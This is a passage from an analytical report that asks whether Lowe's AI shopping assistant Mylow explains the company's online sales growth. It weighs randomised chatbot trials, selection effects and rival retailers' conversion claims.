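Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he says nobody independent reviewed the statistics. The paper also came out before the end of the refund period its main measure is supposed to cover.

Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 assistant but only 10.0% more than no assistant. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 assistant brought in about 6% less per visitor than no assistant, which the paper doesn't discuss. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

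The 16.9% rise in revenue is odd in another way. The two assistants looked identical until a visitor sent a first message, so the whole difference must come from the 8% of visitors who did. Javo's conversion rate among them was 21.6% higher. For that to raise revenue across all visitors by that much, this 8% would have to account for more than three-quarters of the sites' revenue, unless Javo's users also spent much more per order. Tannenbaum had expected a rise of only 1% to 4%.

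His comparison with human sellers is more believable because it agrees with Fang and colleagues' findings. On 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of Javo's users and 11.20% of the people who chatted with staff bought something or became a sales lead. Javo cost 6 cents per conversation, and staff cost $3.40.

Other experiments found no gain, or a loss. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy (2025)* reports an experiment with real customers in which developers made a shopping assistant ask more questions before recommending anything. Conversations became longer, but conversion rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The same change at Lowe's would add to Mylow's question count without necessarily increasing sales.

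Tannenbaum also describes a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots tried to persuade customers to renew loans. The chatbots did as well as proficient human workers when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Lowe's presents Mylow as AI, but a loss on that scale seems unlikely because its customers choose to open it and have probably become used to chatbots since 2019.

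### Returns, order size and newer customers

The trials give little sign that assistants raise sales by talking people into purchases they later return. Wang and colleagues found that the return rate fell by 12.55% among consumers who could see the assistant. However, they studied live video selling, which encourages impulse purchases, so there were probably more bad decisions to prevent than on an ordinary website.

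In the marketplace trials, return rates fell by 3.9% with AI-written product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written push messages. The pre-sale chatbot had no detectable effect on returns, but only 3,076 people in that trial bought anything, so the result is compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 13% rise.

ProMarket reports on an experiment in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products. A low return rate doesn't prove that customers chose well, because someone who overpays for a good faucet has no obvious reason to return it.

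The evidence on order size is mixed. Fang and colleagues found no significant change in average spending per buyer in any of the five trials that measured it, so sales rose because more people bought. In the live video trial, spending rose much more than the number of orders, which implies that the average order grew by about 8%. Neither study involved projects that need several products at once, so neither is a good test of whether Mylow leads customers to buy the wrench along with the cartridge.

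The pre-sale chatbot raised spending by 28% among shoppers who had bought little in the previous month and by 7% among the others. Chance could just about explain that gap, but it is a less likely explanation for the similar gaps found with the search tool, product descriptions and push messages. Newcomers probably learn more from a chatbot or a good description than people who already know the site.

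However, established customers may use an assistant more than newcomers do. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant (2026)* studied one on Ctrip, a Chinese travel website. About 6% of users had tried it, and adoption was strongest among people with an established relationship with the site. If Mylow attracts the same kind of customer, its users will have a high conversion rate but relatively little to gain from its help.

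### Randomised effects beside a ratio of three

The marketplace's chatbot made shoppers with a question 1.22 times as likely to buy, and 1.30 times at the top of the 95% range. A company with that chatbot could truthfully report a threefold conversion rate if customers who ask questions would be about 2.5 times as likely to buy as other visitors even without it, since 2.5 × 1.22 is about 3.

Tannenbaum's planning figures show that people in the industry expect an assistant's users to convert at a much higher rate than non-users, even when the assistant has only a small effect on conversion. Before his trial, he assumed that 2.2% of all visitors would convert, that 8% would use the assistant and that 8% of those users would convert. Users would then convert at nearly five times the rate of non-users, but he predicted that the assistant would raise the whole site's conversion rate by only 2%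 to 7%.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of Javo's effect on its users. An 8% rise on a conversion rate of 2.2% is 0.18 percentage points. Dividing that by the 8% of visitors who used Javo gives a rise of 2.2 points among users. They converted at 8%, so without Javo they would have converted at 5.8%, and Javo would have made them about 1.4 times as likely to buy. That is a substantial effect, even if his reported result is somewhat too high.

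Tannenbaum also divides the 10.0% rise in revenue by the share of visitors who used Javo, which gives 124%. He warns that this isn't the causal effect on those users. The figure expresses their gain as a percentage of what an average visitor spends. If they would have spent three times the average without Javo, the same gain would raise their spending by only 41%.

Comparisons without randomisation also vary widely. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites two industry studies of visitors who reached shops through a language model. In one, they converted at 6.7%, compared with 3.9% for visitors from ordinary search. In the other, the rates were 15.9% and 1.8%. The ratios are 1.7 and 8.8, so Mylow's ratio of three is unremarkable by comparison. Most of the gap between the two studies' ratios probably comes from differences in the sites and their visitors.

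### How far the results apply to Lowe's

The marketplace sells cheap goods across borders. Buyers in the chatbot trial spent about $27 on average, while the average purchase at Lowe's is $107.90. Many of the marketplace's customers also shop in a language its sellers don't speak, so a chatbot that answers in any language solves a problem few Lowe's customers have.

An assistant's effect depends even more on what shoppers would have without it. In the chatbot trial, they would have had no answer, but someone who doesn't use Mylow can still read a how-to guide or ask a store associate. Mylow's effect should therefore be smaller than the chatbot's, at least for easy questions.

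But home improvement shoppers have doubts that an assistant can resolve. Wang and colleagues found their assistant particularly helpful for products that buyers were unsure about. A replacement part that may not fit is a good example. In the marketplace trial, the chatbot raised conversion by 30% for less popular products and by 10% for the most popular ones. Lowe's carries thousands of obscure parts that few customers could choose without help.

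The marketplace's chatbot trial used a 2023 model, so Mylow's answers are probably much better than that chatbot's were. But the GPT-5.2 result, if it is right, suggests that a better model doesn't guarantee more sales. The published trials may make AI look more useful than it is on average, because the marketplace's managers chose the uses they thought most promising.

A trial at Lowe's would need to last longer than most of these experiments, because someone who asks Mylow about a new bathroom in March may not buy the tiles until June. It would also need to include purchases in stores. Lowe's could do this by randomising members of its loyalty programme, whose purchases it can presumably track online and in stores, but the result would then apply only to members.

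## What the assistant could add to sales, and what rivals report

Even if Mylow caused the whole threefold difference in conversion, its effect on Lowe's online sales would depend on what share of visitors use it. Lowe's hasn't published that share, but its count of customers' questions puts an upper limit on it.

### A ceiling on extra orders

Call the share of online visitors who use Mylow s, and suppose that everyone else buys at a rate c. If Mylow causes the whole difference, its users would also have bought at c without it. With it, they buy at 3c, so the conversion rate of the whole website is

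(1 − s) × c + s × 3c = c × (1 + 2s)

Orders are therefore higher by s × (3 − 1), or 2s, than they would be without Mylow. Sales rise by the same percentage if the average order stays the same size. In the invented shop, where 3.4% of visitors used the assistant, orders rise by 6.8%. Lowe's online sales grew by 15.7% in the second quarter of 2026. For Mylow to raise orders by that much, about 7.9% of visitors (15.7% ÷ 2) would have to use it.

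The increase is smaller if Mylow's users were keener to buy from the start. Suppose that without it they would have bought at b times the non-users' rate, where b is the selection effect. Orders then rise by

s × (3 − b) ÷ (1 + s × (b − 1))

The table applies this to three causal effects. The last, 1.22, is the effect that Fang and colleagues measured for a marketplace's pre-sale chatbot.

| Share of visitors using the assistant | Extra orders if the causal effect is 3 | If it is 1.5 | If it is 1.22 |
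|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3.4% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 7.85% | 15.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 40% | 16.7% | 8.4% |

The column for a causal effect of 3 gives an upper limit only if Mylow's users would otherwise have been at least as likely to buy as other visitors. It also leaves out any increase in order size. But some of the extra online orders may replace purchases in Lowe's own stores, which would make the company's gain smaller than the website's.

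### How many visitors can have used it

In November 2026, Digital Commerce 360 reported that Mylow was still handling 1 million questions a month. If a visit counts as using Mylow only when the customer asks a question, at most 1 million visits a month can count.

Lowe's receives perhaps 9.4 million online orders a month, assuming as before that an online order is about as large as the average purchase. If 3% of visits end in an order, the website gets about 313 million visits a month. Mylow then accounts for at most 0.32% of them and could add at most about 0.6% to orders.

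The 3% is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Mylow could be involved in 3.4% of visits only if about a third of all visits ended in an order, including nine in ten of those with Mylow. A share of 7.85% would require a conversion rate of 191% among Mylow users, which is impossible.

Several assumptions could be wrong at once. Suppose the website converts 6% of visits, the average online order is twice as large as the average purchase, and customers ask 1.5 million questions a month. The ceiling is then 3.8%, still less than one-fourth of second-quarter growth.

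The biggest uncertainty is what Lowe's counts as use. For example, if someone asks one question and comes back four times that month, Lowe's may count them as a Mylow user on all five visits. If that were typical, the share would be five times as large, at 1.6%, and the ceiling would be 3.2%. So Mylow could have contributed usefully to online sales, but it is very unlikely to account for most of their growth.

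### Why growth over a year is a different comparison

The ceiling compares Lowe's sales with what they would be without Mylow, while the 15.7% is growth from May to July 2025, when Mylow already existed, to the same months of 2026. The 2025 sales already include any that Mylow added, so it can raise the growth rate only if its contribution increased.

Suppose that in the summer of 2025, 2% of visitors used Mylow and bought at twice the rate of other visitors, and that Mylow caused all of the difference. It would then have raised orders by 2% that summer. To produce growth of 15.7% on its own a year later, it would have to make orders 18% higher than they would be without it (1.157 × 1.02 − 1). If users then bought at three times the rate of other visitors, 9% of visitors would have to use Mylow, compared with 7.9% if nobody had used it the summer before.

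This correction is probably small for the second quarter, because few people can have used Mylow in its first months, but it matters more for the third. By November 2025, Mylow and Companion were answering almost a million questions a month, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). A year later, Mylow was answering 1 million a month. The earlier number included questions from associates, so customers' use has probably grown, but not by enough to explain much of a 17.4% rise in online sales. If the same share of visitors used an assistant in both years, with the same effect, it would add nothing to growth even if it raised sales a lot in each year.

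### What the accounts show

Lowe's online growth has sped up since Mylow's launch, mostly in one step early in 2026.

| Quarter ending | Total sales | Comparable sales growth | Online sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $20.8 billion | 0.4% | 11.4% |
| 30 January 2026 | $20.6 billion | 1.3% | 10.5% |
| 1 May 2026 | $23.1 billion | Positive | Over 15% |
| 31 July 2026 | $26.0 billion | 0.2% | 15.7% |
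| 30 October 2026 | $22.8 billion | 1.8% | 17.4% |

Customer Experience Dive reported the growth rates for October 2025, and the call transcript on Finviz has the online figure for January. The total for the quarter to May comes from Lowe's quarterly report (2026).

The step up coincided with the new delivery offers. In August Ellison said free and same-day delivery, launched early in the year, "really drove our online business", according to LSEG StreetEvents. In the same answer he called Mylow "a very, very nice addition" and said it was among the things "playing a huge role", but he didn't say how much each contributed to the growth.

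Mylow's conversion ratio rose at about the same time. In February 2026, Digital Commerce 360 reported that online shoppers who used the assistant were buying at twice the rate of those who didn't, and by May Ellison said the rate was triple. A better Mylow could have contributed to both increases, but so could delivery offers, which give people who already know what they need a reason to order online.

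Ellison also credits the marketplace, where outside companies sell through Lowe's website. In November he said it lets Lowe's offer both cheap and luxury goods "without adding inventory". A marketplace can raise online sales without better advice, because it gives customers more to buy. In August he also cited pages tailored to each customer and the value of the loyalty programmes.

More visitors came to the website too, and Mylow probably attracts few of them. If visits rose by 8% over the year and the average online order by 2.3%, a 4.7% rise in the conversion rate would be enough to produce online sales growth of 15.7% (1.08 × 1.023 × 1.047 ≈ 1.157). That 4.7% would include the effects of faster delivery and every improvement to the website, as well as Mylow's. The 2.3% is the increase Lowe's reported for comparable purchases across the business. The 8% is invented, but Lowe's knows the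 real figure and could publish it.

Stephanie Harris of PartnerCentric, who had cautioned against attributing the threefold ratio to Mylow, told Digital Commerce 360 that Lowe's stores fulfill roughly half of its online orders. She also doubted that growth of 17.4% could last, because convenience "cannot create a renovation budget that a customer does not have". In a survey by her company, 42% of the 696 shoppers influenced by AI named price as their most common reason for not buying something they had considered.

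### From online sales to the whole company

Online sales are a fairly small part of Lowe's business, so even a large increase in them would raise the company's total sales only modestly. Digital Commerce 360 projected online sales of $12.17 billion for 2025, 14% of the $86.3 billion Lowe's sold in that fiscal year.

Lowe's quarterly figures imply a similar online share. Online growth of 15.7% added about 1.95 percentage points to comparable sales, so online sales must have been about 1.95 ÷ 15.7, or 12.4%, of comparable sales a year earlier. Since online sales grew much faster than store sales over that year, the share would now be a little over 14%.

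On that basis, Lowe's sold about $3.0 billion online in the second quarter of 2025 and roughly $470 million more a year later. If Mylow raised online orders by the 0.6% ceiling, it added about $20 million to the quarter's sales. That would account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the 0.2% growth in comparable sales. An effect that small would not be visible in the accounts, because bad weather over one holiday weekend can move comparable sales by more.

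Comparable sales did better in the third quarter, growing 1.8%, but sales in stores seem to have fallen slightly. If online sales were 12% to 14% of the business a year earlier, their 17.4% growth added 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points to comparable growth, which is more than the total. Some of the online growth may therefore have come from store customers who now order from home.

Profit is also a poor guide to the assistant's effect. Lowe's third-quarter profit beat analysts' forecast, but 24/7 Wall St. attributes most of the difference to a tariff refund of about $250 million.

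### What Mylow costs

Neither Ellison nor Brandon Sink, the chief financial officer, said during the August call what Mylow costs. Sink forecast capital expenditure of up to $2.5 billion for the year, which covers stores, technology and the supply chain, according to Digital Commerce 360. Mylow is presumably a small part of that budget, and some of its costs, such as OpenAI's fees, would normally be operating expenses rather than capital expenditure.

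Mylow's answers are probably cheap to produce. Tannenbaum reported that his sales assistant, Javo, cost 6 cents per conversation. At that price, 12 million conversations a year would cost Lowe's about $720,000.

Mylow wouldn't need to sell much to cover the cost of its conversations. If 0.32% of visits involved it and it made those customers 1.22 times as likely to buy, online sales would rise by about 0.17%, or $21 million a year. At Lowe's gross margin of 33%, that is around $7 million, nearly ten times the cost of the conversations. After that cost, the remainder might pay for a couple of dozen engineers, before the cost of delivering the goods. On these figures, Mylow could easily be worth having, but its effect on sales would be far too small to explain the company's online growth. It may also save money, for example by answering questions that would otherwise go to a call centre.

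### What rival retailers report

Other large retailers have made claims about their assistants, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Retailer and assistant | Date | Claim | Measure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe's, Mylow | August 2026 | Three times the rate | Conversion rate | Online customers who don't use it |
| Williams-Sonoma, Olive | September 2026 | Three times the rate | Conversion rate | Customers who don't use it |
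| Amazon, Rufus | October 2025 | 60% more likely to buy | Completed purchases | Apparently, shoppers who don't use it |
| Walmart, Sparky | February 2026 | Orders about 35% larger | Average order value | Customers who don't use it |
| Home Depot, no figure for Magic Apron alone | November 2026 | Growth of about 13% | All digital sales | The same quarter a year earlier |

Williams-Sonoma, which sells cookware and furniture, made the claim closest to Lowe's. Two weeks after Ellison's call, *Williams-Sonoma AI assistants drive customer engagement — and conversions* (Doerer, 2026) reported that customers who use the company's assistant, Olive, convert at three times the rate of those who don't. The headline presents this comparison as cause and effect, as some headlines about Mylow did.

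Home Depot is the company most similar to Lowe's, but its figure is the least like the others. Jansen (2026), in *E-commerce boosts Home Depot, Lowe’s in Q3*, reports that Home Depot's digital sales rose by about 13%, its sixth straight quarter of double-digit online growth. Ann-Marie Campbell, its incoming chief operating officer, credited "AI-enabled search, targeted marketing, expanded assortment" and a faster route from checkout to delivery. Several of these causes, like several on Ellison's list, would have raised sales without a chatbot.

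The gap between 17.4% and 13% can't be treated as Mylow's advantage over Magic Apron, because both companies had an assistant throughout and they differ in delivery, prices and the size of their online business. Home Depot's comparable sales grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, by 2.2% according to *Home Depot reports 4.9% sales growth in third quarter* (Toneguzzi, 2026), against 1.8% at Lowe's. A year earlier, Lowe's had been slightly ahead, by 0.4% to 0.2%. A comparison of the two companies' growth can favour either one, depending on which sales it includes, so Home Depot's faster growth isn't evidence that Mylow is worse than Magic Apron.

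In August 2026, Home Depot also extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all of its more than 2,000 US stores, according to *The Home Depot extends AI assistance in local stores* (Walk-Morris, 2026). Customers can open it in the app or by scanning a code on a sign, ask questions by voice, text or picture, and get directions to a product. If many shoppers use it in stores, a conversion rate for online customers will capture even less of the assistant's effect, because these shoppers pay at a till. Nearly all of them also came to the store to buy something, so comparing them with the average website visitor would greatly exaggerate Magic Apron's effect.

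Amazon makes the boldest claim, though its conversion ratio is lower than Lowe's. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that customers who use Rufus on a shopping trip are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, a ratio of 1.6. That ratio has the same selection problem as Lowe's ratio of 3. Jassy also said Rufus was on track to add over $10 billion a year in incremental sales, a figure Lowe's hasn't given for Mylow. The reliability of Amazon's figure depends on how it estimated what customers would have bought without Rufus, which Jassy didn't explain on the call.

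In February 2026, Walmart said that customers who use Sparky have an average order value about 35% higher than those who don't. This doesn't show whether they order more often. People with a long shopping list have more reason to ask for help, so a large order could just as easily lead someone to use Sparky as result from using it.

### Buying inside ChatGPT

Walmart has also reported poor results from a conversational channel. Late in 2025 it began selling about 200,000 products inside ChatGPT, where customers could pay without leaving the conversation. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told *Wired* in March 2026 that these products converted at about a third of the rate of products that ChatGPT users had to pay for on Walmart's website.

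Walmart's ratio of one third is as hard to interpret as Lowe's ratio of three. The products available to buy inside ChatGPT differed from those sold through links to Walmart's website, and people who click through to a shop's website may already be closer to buying. If Walmart counted everyone who saw a product in the chat but, for the other group, only those who clicked through, the comparison was unfair to ChatGPT.

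Still, both groups began in the same chatbot, so they were probably more alike than Mylow's users and non-users are. The result suggests that where customers pay matters a lot. On Walmart's own website, they have a saved address and a basket they can add to, and they know whom to contact about a return. In response, Walmart planned to put Sparky inside ChatGPT and let customers check out through Walmart's own system.

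This doesn't count against Mylow, which sends people to Lowe's own checkout. It matters more for Lowe's plans for agentic commerce, in which customers let AI tools find products and perhaps buy them. Ellison said in February 2026 that Lowe's was working with "leading digital platforms" to take part. Someone who asks an outside chatbot how to repair a faucet might get good advice but hesitate to buy a cartridge there, because it may not fit. If Lowe's sells through chatbots, it will need to compare those sales with what the same customers would have bought on its website, since a chatbot sale may only replace a website sale.

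### Why two retailers both report three

It would be surprising if the assistants at Lowe's and Williams-Sonoma both roughly tripled people's chance of buying, as the companies' matching figures could suggest. The assistants draw on different catalogues, and someone with a leaking faucet needs the right part today, while choosing a sofa may take months. No trial in the previous section found an effect anywhere near threefold, even when the alternative was no answer at all.

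A simpler explanation is that both companies measure the same way. They compare people who chose to use an assistant with everyone who didn't, so selection would push the ratio well above one at both companies even if their assistants had different effects. Selection alone wouldn't make both ratios exactly three, but companies round their figures and are more likely to announce a high ratio than a low one.

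Amazon's lower ratio fits this explanation. Jassy said 250 million customers had used Rufus in 2025, so its users are probably more typical of Amazon's shoppers than a less popular assistant's users are of a shop's visitors, and selection would inflate the ratio less. However, Amazon's shoppers may also buy so often without help that an assistant has less room to raise their conversion rate. For example, a shop that already converts 40% of its visitors can't triple that rate.

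Lowe's could learn more about what causes the threefold ratio by tracking it as Mylow spreads. If the ratio comes mostly from keen shoppers finding the tool first, it should fall as more casual visitors try it, but it should stay near three if Mylow itself triples people's chance of buying.
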